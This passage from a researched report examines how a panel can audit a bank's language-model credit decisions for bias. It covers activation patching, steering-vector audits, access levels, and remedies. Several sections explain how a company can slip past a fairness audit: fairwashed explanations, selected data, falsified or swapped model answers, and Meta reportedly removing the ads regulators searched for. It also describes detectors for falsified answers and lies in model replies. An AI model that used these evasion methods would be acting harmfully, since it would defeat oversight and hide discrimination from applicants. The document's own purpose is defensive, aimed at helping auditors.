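Part of the mismatch came from how researchers made the comparison. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias in use. The correlation disappeared when the measure was calculated on different texts from those in the application test (r² = 0.025, so one measure explained 2.5% of the variation in the other). *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the Goldfarb-Tarrant analysis with both measures aimed at the same bias. It found moderate to high correlations for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but little or none for detecting hate speech. Even in the pronoun task, a WEAT score of zero could coincide with a noticeable gap in accuracy.

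The mismatch also appears in language models. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) asked models from six open families to recommend books, films and games, changing only the user's stated gender, age or race. They checked whether larger changes in a model's activations went with larger changes in its recommendations across users. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, rarely exceeded 0.22. Some users got nearly the same list despite a large change in activations.

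*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly treat bias as a set of related measurements that depend on context. For the bank's panel, a probe result, like a high score on a word test, is only a reason to check for a connection to loan decisions.

### Tracing the path to a decision

A panel can look for that connection directly with activation patching. It runs the model on two versions of an application and saves the activations, then reruns one version, replacing some of its activations with those from the other.

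Suppose the probability of approval is 80% with a White name and 74% with a Black one. The panel reruns the Black-named version, but copies in the activations for the final word at layer 20 from the White-named run. If the probability rises to 77%, those activations carry about half of the difference:

(77 − 74) / (80 − 74) = 50%

Repeating this for other words and layers shows where the name influences the decision. The results may be quite different from a probe's. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that probes could detect stereotypes in the middle layers of the models it studied, well before the layers that drove the output.

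*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) applied patching to OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model that made the patient a woman too often when it invented patient histories for some diseases. The researchers copied the activations for the word "Male" at layer 18 into the last part of the disease name "multiple sclerosis". This changed the patient to a man and left the rest of the history much the same, but it worked only when they multiplied the copied activations by at least two.

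Activity inside a model is, on its own, a poor guide to what affects its answers. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, asked three open models to infer a patient's race from clinical notes that mentioned only indirect cues such as a language or country. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. One group of its neurons (individual activations within a layer) responded to indirect cues such as Asian countries, and another to explicit terms such as "Asian". The first group was more active, but changing the second affected the answers more. The strongest changes also damaged the output, leaving Qwen2.5-7B with no usable answer 63% of the time.

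Researchers disagree about whether a bias has a precise location in a model. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) traced gender and demographic bias in GPT-2 and Llama 2 mostly to certain connections and layers. Hu and colleagues found information about race spread over many neurons, and Tripathy and Buckmann could not link such information to specific features in Gemma-3. If the information is spread out, the panel may be unable to name the part responsible for a bias, but it can still change the model's representation of the attribute as a whole.

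### A steering audit, step by step

A steering vector, which is a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept such as femininity as opposed to masculinity, makes such a change possible. Adding it to the activations should make the model process an application as if the applicant were more feminine, without changing the text. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) presents a six-step audit based on this method. Its running example is a bank that uses a language model to rate applicants as good or bad credit risks.

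1. Determine the context. The auditor establishes who uses the model, what goes in and what comes out.
2. Define the requirements. Credit ratings should not depend on gender, so the model must be invariant to it. For other concepts the requirement may be the opposite: an admissions model, for example, should respond to grades.
3. Write the test cases. The auditor turns applicants' data into text and removes gender or sets it to "unknown".
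4. Extract the steering vector. This takes a separate set of texts, which need not be about loans. For gender, Cyberey and colleagues used sentences that ChatGPT had written to reflect gender stereotypes. They weighted each text by how strongly the model itself associated it with one gender, and used further texts to choose the best layer.
5. Steer the model. The auditor runs every application at a range of strengths, written λ (lambda). Cyberey and colleagues used 11 values from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine).
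6. Calculate the sensitivity and compare it with a threshold.

An application without a stated gender may still contain proxies for it, such as the applicant's job. The method therefore first removes whatever gender signal the activations already contain, then adds a controlled amount:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv, where ρ = (h − h₀) · v̂

Here h is the original list of activations, h′ is the changed list, and h₀ is the average activation for neutral texts. The vector v̂ is the concept direction with a length of 1, and v has the same direction but a different length. The number ρ measures how far the application already leans towards one gender, so subtracting ρv̂ brings every application to the same neutral point.

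That length comes from the model's behaviour on the extraction texts. Suppose that, excluding extremes, the texts range from −6 to 6 along the concept direction, while the model's preference for one gender over the other ranges from −0.8 to 0.8. The length is then 12 / 1.6 = 7.5. This scaling is meant to keep λ within a range the model normally produces.

An example with only two activations shows the whole calculation. Let the concept direction be (1, 0), with a length of 1 after scaling too, and let the neutral reference be (0, 0). An application has activations (2, 1), and the rest of the model calculates the risk score by multiplying them by 0.05 and 0.3 and adding the results. Without steering, the score is 2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.40. The existing signal is ρ = 2, and removing it leaves (0, 1). Adding λ times the concept direction gives (λ, 1), so the score becomes

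0.3 + 0.05λ

| Steering strength λ | Activations | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 1) | 0.25 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0.30 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.35 |

The sensitivity is the slope of the score against λ, here 0.05. If the first output weight were zero, the slope would be zero too. A probe could still find the concept in the activations, but it could not show that the concept had no effect on the score.

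In a real model the relationship is not a perfect straight line, so Cyberey and colleagues fit a regression line through the results for all applications and steering strengths. The slope could be close to zero even if steering changed the risk scores, either because steering in both directions raised them equally or because it raised some applicants' scores and lowered others'. The panel should therefore also look at the full curves.

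A sensitivity of 5 points means that the output changes by 5 points when λ rises by 1, so moving λ from −1 to 1 changes it by about 10. An output test reports the gap between two groups of applications. Both figures are in percentage points, but they measure different things, so a larger steering figure doesn't necessarily mean that the output test missed something.

### What the steering audit found

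Cyberey and colleagues tested models on four simulated tasks, covering credit, criminal trials, college admissions and medical exam questions. For credit, the models rated 1,000 real profiles from a German dataset. For criminal trials, they decided whether to convict a defendant and whether to impose the death penalty, based only on a sentence of text in African American or standard English. This resembled an earlier test by Hofmann and colleagues. Three general models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) did all four tasks, and specialised models for law, finance and medicine did the ones in their field. All were open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems.

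Both methods found little bias in admissions and medicine, mostly differences of less than 1 point. This is reassuring, because a method that flagged bias everywhere would be useless to a panel. Admissions had some exceptions, including one that shows steering doesn't always find the larger effect. When the application stated the applicant's race, Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rate differed by 3.18 points, while steering with two different race vectors gave scores of 0.88 and 0.14.

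The results differed more on credit. The table shows the effect on the rate of "bad risk" ratings, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean that women, or applications steered towards femininity, were rated "bad risk" less often.

| Model | Stated gender changed | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.82 | −4.26 |
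| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −0.93 | −2.94 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −3.66 | −2.15 | −1.84 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the word "male" to "female" produced a gap of less than 1 point, but steering gave a sensitivity of about 5. The results with first names suggest that the steering result was more than an artefact. Cyberey and colleagues removed the stated gender and inserted first names from US birth records. With names that belong almost entirely to one gender, Llama's gap rose to 4.26 points. With a wider mix of names, including many used for both genders, it was as low as 0.54.

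The names test is the best evidence for the method because it used ordinary inputs and measured only outputs. It also shows that the panel could have found the bias without white-box access if it had thought to use strongly gendered names. Steering was useful because it indicated that the first output test had missed something.

The evidence on convictions is less clear. In this table, positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants, or more convictions when the model is steered towards the Black end of the race vector.

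| Model | Dialect changed | Stated race changed | Steering, vector from dialect texts | Steering, vector from texts about racial identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B (legal model) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The contrast is most striking in Saul-7B, where dialect produces a gap of about 3 points and the steering score is about 20. But the steering score fell from 19.66 to 4.62 when the race vector came from another dataset. Cyberey and colleagues think the score fell because the two vectors came from different layers and had different scaling. The vectors' cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.58. A panel could reasonably report that both vectors point to more convictions, but it should not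 present 20 points as the size of the bias.

The output tests were less consistent. For Saul-7B, changing the dialect suggested a bias against Black defendants, while stating the defendant's race suggested a much larger bias in their favour. For the three general models, the two output tests agreed on the direction, but steering contradicted both. This may be because models overcorrect when a prompt mentions race, as the earlier dialect research suggests, while steering detects a hidden association. Alternatively, the race vector may contain something besides race. Cyberey and colleagues used the names check only on credit, so the conviction results lack the same confirmation.

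They also checked whether steering disturbed other information in the loan application. For each variable, such as credit history, they calculated a Sobol' index, which is the share of the variation in scores that the variable explains by itself:

S = variance of the average score across the variable's values / variance of all scores

In Llama-3.1-8B, credit history explained 33% of the variation when the profile contained no gender or name, 34% with steering, and 37% with names. Across all models, steering changed the shares of the five most important variables by no more than about 1 percentage point, while adding names changed one share by 7 points. Steering thus seems to have little effect on how much the main financial factors matter. The check cannot rule out that the vector also carries traits that are not on the loan form, such as warmth or assertiveness, which is plausible because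 the vector was built from gender stereotypes.

### How far to trust a steering score

Different vectors can produce the same effect. In the example with two activations, the concept direction (1, 0) raises the score by 0.05. The direction (−5, 1) points almost the opposite way but raises the score by the same amount, because −5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.05. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this for small changes. They also tested vectors for five traits, including politeness and formality, in two open models. Adding a random perpendicular direction to a vector made a negligible difference to its effect on average. So a vector that changes a decision may not be the one the model normally uses.

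The strength of the intervention is a separate problem. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied vectors that changed how two models handled simple language tasks. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural change in activations, and steering at the natural size had little effect. One of the models also responded to several other structured directions of the same size, so an auditor needs to compare the race vector with control vectors before calling the effect specific to race.

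In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment, adding 5 to 40 times the average difference between the activations for Black and White names at certain layers reversed almost all the model's decisions. The effect was much stronger in one racial direction than the other, and the stronger direction in Gemma-3 was the weaker one in Qwen2.5. Changing a name adds this difference only once, on average, and that left approval rates equal. The result is evidence that somebody could push the model into discriminating, but little evidence on whether the bank's applicants face discrimination now.

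The scaling used by Cyberey and colleagues reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They set the range of λ using texts full of gender or dialect cues, and loan applications may vary much less. The panel could measure ρ for a sample of real applications to see how much of the range they cover. If nearly all of them fall between −0.2 and 0.2, a slope of 5 points corresponds to a difference of at most about 2 points between any two of those applications.

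Steering also works better for some concepts and inputs than for others. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the pairs of texts used to build the vector differed in a consistent direction, and when the vector clearly separated the two kinds of text. A panel can check both conditions before the audit. When Van Koevering and Field steered the writing style in their model, the output stayed coherent only within a narrow range of steering strengths.

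A smaller internal difference may not mean fairer decisions, either. Lu and colleagues used steering to cut the difference in activations by up to a factor of eight, yet the recommendations for different groups moved further apart in every condition they tested. Removing an internal direction as a remedy for bias could therefore widen the gap in recommendations between groups.

Steering partly addresses the objection by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. It measures how an internal change affects the decision itself, whereas WEAT measures only an association, so the effect has to be guessed. But steering doesn't show that real applications cause such a change, and the size of the score depends on the vector and its scaling. A panel could use steering to decide where to look, then design an output test with stronger cues, as Cyberey and colleagues did with names. If the output test shows a gap,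 the panel can report biased decisions. Otherwise, it should report the steering result separately, as a sensitivity that it has not observed in use.

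## What each level of access adds, and how a company can cheat

Steering and patching need white-box access, which developers rarely give to outsiders. Before a panel demands this access from the bank's supplier, it should know which questions it could answer with less access and whether it can trust the company's answers.

### How much access researchers ask for

The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, takes the most modest position on access. Its *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) says a researcher may need only a system's inputs and outputs to learn whether it has produced unlawfully discriminatory outcomes. Other questions need more access. For example, one group that commented to the agency wanted auditors to have the architecture and parameters too, so they could assess what criminals could do with a stolen model.

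Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares what an auditor could learn from the training data, the training procedure, the untrained architecture and the finished model, and concludes that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. Only the finished model gives direct evidence of how the system behaves. The same data can produce models that differ in how fairly they treat people, because the result also depends on the training procedure and on details such as the parameters' starting values. A panel that had the bank's training data but could not submit an application could suspect the model of bias but could not measure it.

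The other material can still show auditors where to look. Around 2017, one of Facebook's ranking formulas gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had read the formula could have asked about it much earlier. Black-box tests also reveal little about what developers intended, which often matters in US law.

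Cen and Alur also point out that the rules of an audit affect how much a company wants to share. If the panel presumes that the bank's model is fair unless the data show otherwise, the bank benefits from sharing very little. With only 100 applicants per group, a real gap of 10 points would usually not be statistically significant. If the panel instead presumes a gap until the bank rules one out, the bank has a reason to share more. New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software calls for statistically significant results but does not specify which presumption applies.

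Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too weak for a rigorous audit, and several of their reasons apply to bias. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its internal reasoning is biased. The auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately. If the bank's software deletes any mention of race before the model processes an application, a black-box test measures only the combined effect, and a bias could reappear when someone changes the filter. A black-box test that finds a gap also gives little guidance on how to fix it.

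White-box access could also strengthen a finding of no bias. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only collect answers that show no tailoring. If a classifier could not predict from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence. It would still not be proof, because the classifier can miss information that the activations contain.

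Google argued the opposite when it lobbied the European Union on its AI law in 2021. It wrote that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but much of their evidence concerns attacks that make a model produce dangerous or forbidden content. A single failure matters there, and access to the parameters makes failures easier to find. A gap in approval rates is an average over many decisions, so a few rare failures barely change it. The case for white-box access is therefore weaker if the panel only wants to measure the gap.

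To find out where biases come from, Marin-Llobet and colleagues also ask developers to give bias researchers checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. By comparing them, researchers could learn whether a bias came from the original training text or from later training on human feedback. The group also wants developers to disclose their data sources and keep older models available, so that researchers can follow a bias from one generation to the next. Older models would help settle the group's own disputed claim that hidden bias is getting worse. They note that other safety evaluators have begun to get deeper access, but bias researchers have not.

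### An experiment on access, queries and computing power

These positions rest mostly on argument. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much different resources improve an audit. In each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model this network could read, how many queries it could make, and its number of parameters, which stood in for computing power.

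One task was to estimate a demographic parity gap. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each on 5,000 artificial records containing a yes-or-no group attribute and four other numbers. During training they penalised some classifiers for treating the groups differently and rewarded others for it, which produced a wide range of gaps. They trained the auditor on 1,155 classifiers with known gaps and tested it on 253 it had not seen. The auditor had between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate, split equally between the two groups. At the lowest level of access it received only the classifier's predictions. Higher levels added the raw score and then the three hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

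The table shows how much each resource reduced the average error, in percentage points. If the true gap is 10 points and the auditor estimates 13, the error is 3 points.

| Resource | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|
| Deeper access to the model | 1 to 3 points |
| More queries (for auditors with at least 10,000 parameters) | 4 to 10 points |
| A larger auditor network | 2 to 10 points |

Goyal and colleagues explain that access has a small effect because a parity gap is the difference between two average outputs. The outputs already contain the information the auditor needs, so the main limit is how many outputs the auditor has.

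A real panel could simply subtract one group's approval rate from the other's, without using a neural network. Computing power would hardly matter, and the panel could send far more than 100 queries. If the model approves about half of each group, the typical random error in the measured gap is 10 percentage points with 50 applications per group (the most in the experiment) and 1 point with 5,000. A panel that can send thousands of applications would therefore gain little from reading the model's activations to measure this gap.

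Access mattered much more when the auditor had to detect falsified answers. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer that sometimes reported the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision but otherwise look plausible. At the bank, this would be like answering a question about a refused applicant with the approval of a very similar one. The auditor received the query and the reported response, and had to judge whether the model had given that response to that query.

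The measure of success was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen falsified answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose two falsified answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The falsified answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1.

With predictions alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters the auditor had. The raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. With every layer visible, the AUROC averaged about 0.7 across query counts and auditor sizes, which is better than chance but not reliable. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

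"Approve" is a plausible answer to many applications, so it doesn't show which one the model processed. The first hidden layer is closest to the input and probably retains details of the applicant that later layers lose. If those details don't match the application the auditor sent, the answer is suspect.

In the remaining task, the auditor had to detect lies in replies from four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. But an auditor that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie used in its training averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, and more training examples often made this worse. A detector for hidden bias could have the same problem if a panel trained it on one type of bias and used it to look for another.

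These results have limits for a bias panel. The two tasks closest to its work used artificial data with five inputs and classifiers with fewer than 1,000 parameters, whereas the bank's model takes free text and has billions of parameters. The main charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, so a typical auditor would do worse. The auditor could read activations but could not change them, retrain the model or inspect its training data, so the experiment did not test most of the techniques that Casper and colleagues want white-box access for.

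Goyal and colleagues' finding is also consistent with the steering results, in which Cyberey and colleagues found signs of a gender effect that their first output test had missed. Goyal and colleagues estimated the gap for applicants drawn from a fixed population, and outputs are enough for that. Steering tests whether a decision depends on an internal concept, even if none of the test applications activates that concept strongly. If the cue in the panel's applications doesn't trigger the bias, sending 10,000 more of them, or reading every activation to improve the estimate, would only confirm that the gap on those applications is close to zero.

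### How a company can pass with a biased system

All of these comparisons, except the test with falsified answers, assume that the panel's evidence is genuine. Cen and Alur write that AI has an advantage over human decision-makers because its answers in a black-box audit are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. But there is no such guarantee if the company controls the connection between the panel and the model, and Cen and Alur leave open how to make audits proof against manipulation.

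Fairwashing means presenting a biased system so that it passes a fairness audit. Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the term in *Fairwashing* (2019) to describe misleading explanations. Their program, LaundryML, searches for simple lists of rules that closely reproduce a biased model's decisions but look fair. A company could then present these rules as the reason for its decisions.

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group without justification. The bank could tell a rejected applicant "you would have got the loan if you belonged to a different group", but it can instead say that double the income would have been enough. Both explanations may be true of the same model, but only the first would help the applicant bring a discrimination claim.

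Misleading explanations can also hold up when the company makes new decisions. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that misleading explanations built for one set of people also worked for people outside it, and could carry over to other models. A panel therefore can't expose a false explanation just by checking it against a few more cases.

A company can also cheat by supplying selected data. Suppose the bank approved 350 of 500 applicants in group A and 250 of 500 in group B, a gap of 20 points. It could publish 120 approvals and 80 refusals from each group, and anyone who checked the file would find no gap. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, wrote a program that selects records in a similar way, and showed mathematically and in experiments that the fraud is hard to detect.

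A company can also answer auditors with a different model from the one it uses for customers, or change some of the answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the smallest number of changes that could be enough:

changed answers = (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group in the test

With 200 applications per group, a bank that needs to hide 10 percentage points of a gap in approval rates has to change about 20 of its 400 answers. If the smaller group has only 40 applications, 4 changes can be enough, because each one moves that group's approval rate by 2.5 points. A test with few members of a minority group is therefore easy to manipulate as well as imprecise.

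Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of fraud in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. Their models predicted employment from US census data or recognised features in photos of celebrities. The simulated company applied standard methods for repairing biased models, but only when answering the auditor's questions, and left its service to other users unchanged. It could hide differences of 10 to 20 points between groups, and most of the methods could hide the gap completely.

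Even a company that answers honestly during the audit can change the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, assume that the new model must give the same answers as the old one on every case the auditor checked, but can do anything elsewhere. The company can then increase the gap by at least

(N − B) / size of the larger group

where B is the number of cases the auditor checked, and N is the number of decisions the company would have to reverse to make the gap as large as possible.

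Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people in each group and the audited model approves half of each. To create the largest possible gap, the company would approve everyone in one group and refuse everyone in the other, changing 500 decisions in each, so N is 1,000. If the panel checks 200 cases, the company can still open a gap of 800 / 1,000, or 80 points, without contradicting any audited answer. This is a worst case, and a bank that did it would turn away many good borrowers, which people would probably notice. In the experiments by Verma and colleagues, which used ordinary types of model, the increases were smaller than the formula allows. Larger audits reduced them further but did not eliminate them.

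I know of no documented case in these studies of a company cheating in a bias audit, but a similar case involves scam ads. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters investigation into Meta's Ad Library, a public database that regulators can search for fraudulent ads. According to Reuters, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. The regulators' searches then returned fewer scam ads, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on its advertisers.

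### Making manipulation harder

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes an arms race between companies that fake compliance and auditors who try to detect it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that regulators usually have to notify a company before an audit, which gives it time to prepare. A panel could avoid this by testing unannounced, sending questions to the bank's public chatbot from ordinary accounts. This is harder with loan applications, because the bank checks applicants' identities. The Meta case also suggests that a company can come to recognise repeated questions even if nobody has announced an audit.

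A panel can also compare the audit answers with deployed behaviour. It could ask recent applicants what decision they received, then include their applications in the audit. If the company falsifies some answers, the chance that at least one of these checks exposes it is, according to Godinot and colleagues,

1 − (1 − q × m / n)^k

Here n is the number of questions in the audit, m is the number of falsified answers, k is the number of checks, and q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a given check. In the bank example, with 20 of 400 answers falsified and q at 80%, 10 checks expose the fraud 34% of the time and 50 checks 87%. This assumes the deployed model always gives the same answer to the same application. If its answers vary at random, the panel has to compare approval rates instead.

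Godinot and colleagues make such checks more effective by hiding which questions count:

1. The panel and the company agree on a large pool of applications.
2. The company runs the model on all of them and commits to the answers, so that it cannot change them later.
3. The panel retrieves the answers to a random selection. A cryptographic technique called private information retrieval prevents the company from learning which ones the panel chose.

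To be reasonably sure of passing, the company now has to falsify answers across the whole pool. In one simulation, it tried to hide half of a 16-point racial gap in a model built on the COMPAS data. In an ordinary audit, it had to change 39 of 1,389 answers, and 50 checks had a 68% chance of exposing this. With the hidden selection, it had to change 156 of 2,778, and the chance of detection rose to 90%. The method helped little on a hate speech dataset with a gap of less than 1 point and a small minority group, where the chance of detection rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. The company still knows the full pool, so it can try to make all of it look fair.

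Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest checking the answers against reference data, which are cases where the auditor already knows the right answer. Falsified answers should disagree with this data more often than the model's real answers would. The panel has to keep the data private, because a company that knows it can choose answers that look both fair and genuine. In a test on recognising smiles in photos, which models do very accurately, the gap that a company could hide shrank towards zero as the auditor used more cases. On harder tasks, some of the gap could still be hidden even with 5,000 cases. Lending is probably closer to the harder tasks, because even a good model often misjudges who will repay, so a few extra errors would not be noticeable.

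Misleading explanations are easier to detect if the panel can query the model. When a bank blames a refusal on low income, the panel can resubmit the application with only the name or neighbourhood changed. If the decision changes, the explanation was incomplete at best.

With access to the parameters, the panel can run the model itself, so the company can't falsify individual answers, but it could still hand over a different model from the one it uses. Comparing the model's answers with those customers receive may reveal the substitution, but the formula from Verma and colleagues shows why matching answers on a sample don't prove that the models are the same. Cryptographic proofs that the model is the deployed one could rule out a substitution. The panel also needs to repeat its tests without notice, since even an honest company may change its model for ordinary reasons. Dehghantanha and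 Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn that providers can update models without announcing it, and that outside investigators have no established way to confirm which version they are examining.

A company may also collude with an auditor. Most defences rely on an honest auditor, and even a cryptographic proof that a calculation is correct doesn't guarantee that the auditor entered the model's real answers. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes having several auditors report over many rounds, so that the honest ones can compare each new report with earlier results. A panel could similarly have two teams test the model separately.

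### Which question needs which access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the effect of access with a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can examine its logs, its instructions to the assistant and the documents the assistant retrieved, but it can't look inside the model. The developer can check whether tampered training data caused the behaviour. A regulator that has only the outputs can show what went wrong but has to infer the cause. A bias panel would also have to infer the cause if the firm cooperated but the developer did not.

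The table gives the least access with which a panel can investigate each question.

| Question | Least access | What the panel can do | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a gap? | Black-box, or records of decisions that include each applicant's group | Send paired applications or compare approval rates | Whether the test used the right cues and the company's evidence is genuine |
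| Why is there a gap? | Black-box for the effect of a detail in the application; white-box for the effect of an internal concept | Change one detail at a time, then steer or patch the activations | Whether the steering vector represents only the intended concept |
| Would it appear on untested inputs? | White-box | Look for internal sensitivity, then write new applications that might trigger it | Whether other inputs would still reveal a bias |
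| Where did it arise? | Outside-the-box, plus checkpoints to separate the stages of training | Inspect the training data and compare successive versions of the model | Whether removing the suspected cause would remove the bias |
| Is this the deployed model? | Black-box access to both the audited model and the live system | Compare their answers repeatedly and without notice | Whether they also agree on inputs the panel did not try |

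## From a finding of bias to a safeguard

Suppose the panel finds that the bank's model approves 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B. The right remedy depends on what caused the gap and who can fix it. The bank can change an approval threshold itself, but it may need the developer to retrain a model it bought.

### What a panel can recommend

Changing the threshold, the score an applicant needs for approval, is usually the quickest remedy. If lowering it from 70 to 60 raises approvals to 70% in group A and 60% in group B, the gap in approval rates halves, but the bank will probably make more bad loans. A separate threshold for each group could close the gap completely. This would normally be illegal in US lending, because a lender may not use race or sex as a variable in a credit model, as Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) explains.

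A less discriminatory model serves the bank's purpose about as well as the current one, with a smaller gap. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that such models often exist because two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. When they generated alternative models at random, some had a smaller gap on new data, in a few cases without performing any worse. They also prove that searching for such a model can take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case, but argue that this is unlikely to stop a company.

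Defining "about as well" is harder, and disagreement over it caused the impasse in the Upstart review. The monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, had identified an alternative model that would probably have reduced the disparities for Black applicants. Suppose the current model scores 90.0% on accuracy, give or take half a point, and the alternative scores 89.8%. The monitor would count the alternative as comparable because its score falls within that margin. Upstart objected that this approach would make its models unacceptably less accurate. The monitor replied that if an alternative has to match the current model exactly, lenders may rarely or never adopt one. Upstart then proposed its own alternative, but according to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, the monitor did not validate the company's claims about it.

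US lenders now have less legal reason to look for such models. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that from July 21, 2026, the federal credit rule no longer makes lenders liable for practices that unintentionally harm a group. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that lenders can still be liable for these practices in mortgage lending under the Fair Housing Act, and under some state laws.

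Retraining on different data makes sense if the panel can link the bias to particular data. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, studied hiring decisions by 29 models. Some had been through post-training, in which developers train a model on curated examples to follow human preferences. These models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Comparing ten models before and after post-training showed that it caused most of these differences. In the one model family with fully public training data, the safety examples included 34% less material advocating equality for disabled people than for women, and 40% less than for racial groups. A panel could recommend adding material that advocates equality for disabled people,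 although Wang and colleagues did not retrain a model to see whether this helps.

The panel can also recommend that a person review close cases, but it then has to check the reviewers' decisions as well as the model's, because people discriminate too. In the earlier field experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, human employers gave equally qualified Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses, and disabled applicants 41% fewer.

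Other options are to limit what the bank uses the model for, or to disclose a gap that nobody can fix yet. The table shows the access each remedy requires.

| Safeguard | Access needed to specify it | Access needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Different threshold | Grey-box scores, plus repayment records that include each applicant's group | Records of new decisions |
| Less discriminatory model | Outside-the-box access to training data and code, unless the company builds the candidates | Black-box access to the new model, plus records the company did not use to build it |
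| Retraining on different data | Outside-the-box access to the training data | Black-box access to the retrained model |
| Instructions, or removing details such as names | Black-box access, plus the bank's current instructions | Black-box access to the whole system |
| Removing an internal direction | White-box | White-box to confirm that the edit is running, black-box to measure its effect |
| Human review | Grey-box probabilities, to find close cases | Records of both the model's and the reviewers' decisions |
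| Limit on use | Black-box | Usage logs |
| Disclosure | Black-box | Black-box, to compare the published figures with a new test |

### Telling the model to be fair, or editing it

The cheapest remedy is an instruction not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested such instructions in hiring and compared them with an edit inside the model. They used 111 real résumés from IT workers and varied the names and pronouns to signal a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder about discrimination law to several paragraphs on fairness.

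With simple prompts, the instructions appeared to work. To make the prompts more realistic, Karvonen and Marks then added a company name, job locations and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The racial gap in interview rates, in favour of Black candidates, rose to about 9 points for Claude 4 Sonnet, 8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 for GPT-4o. Removing the diversity language from Meta's text made little difference.

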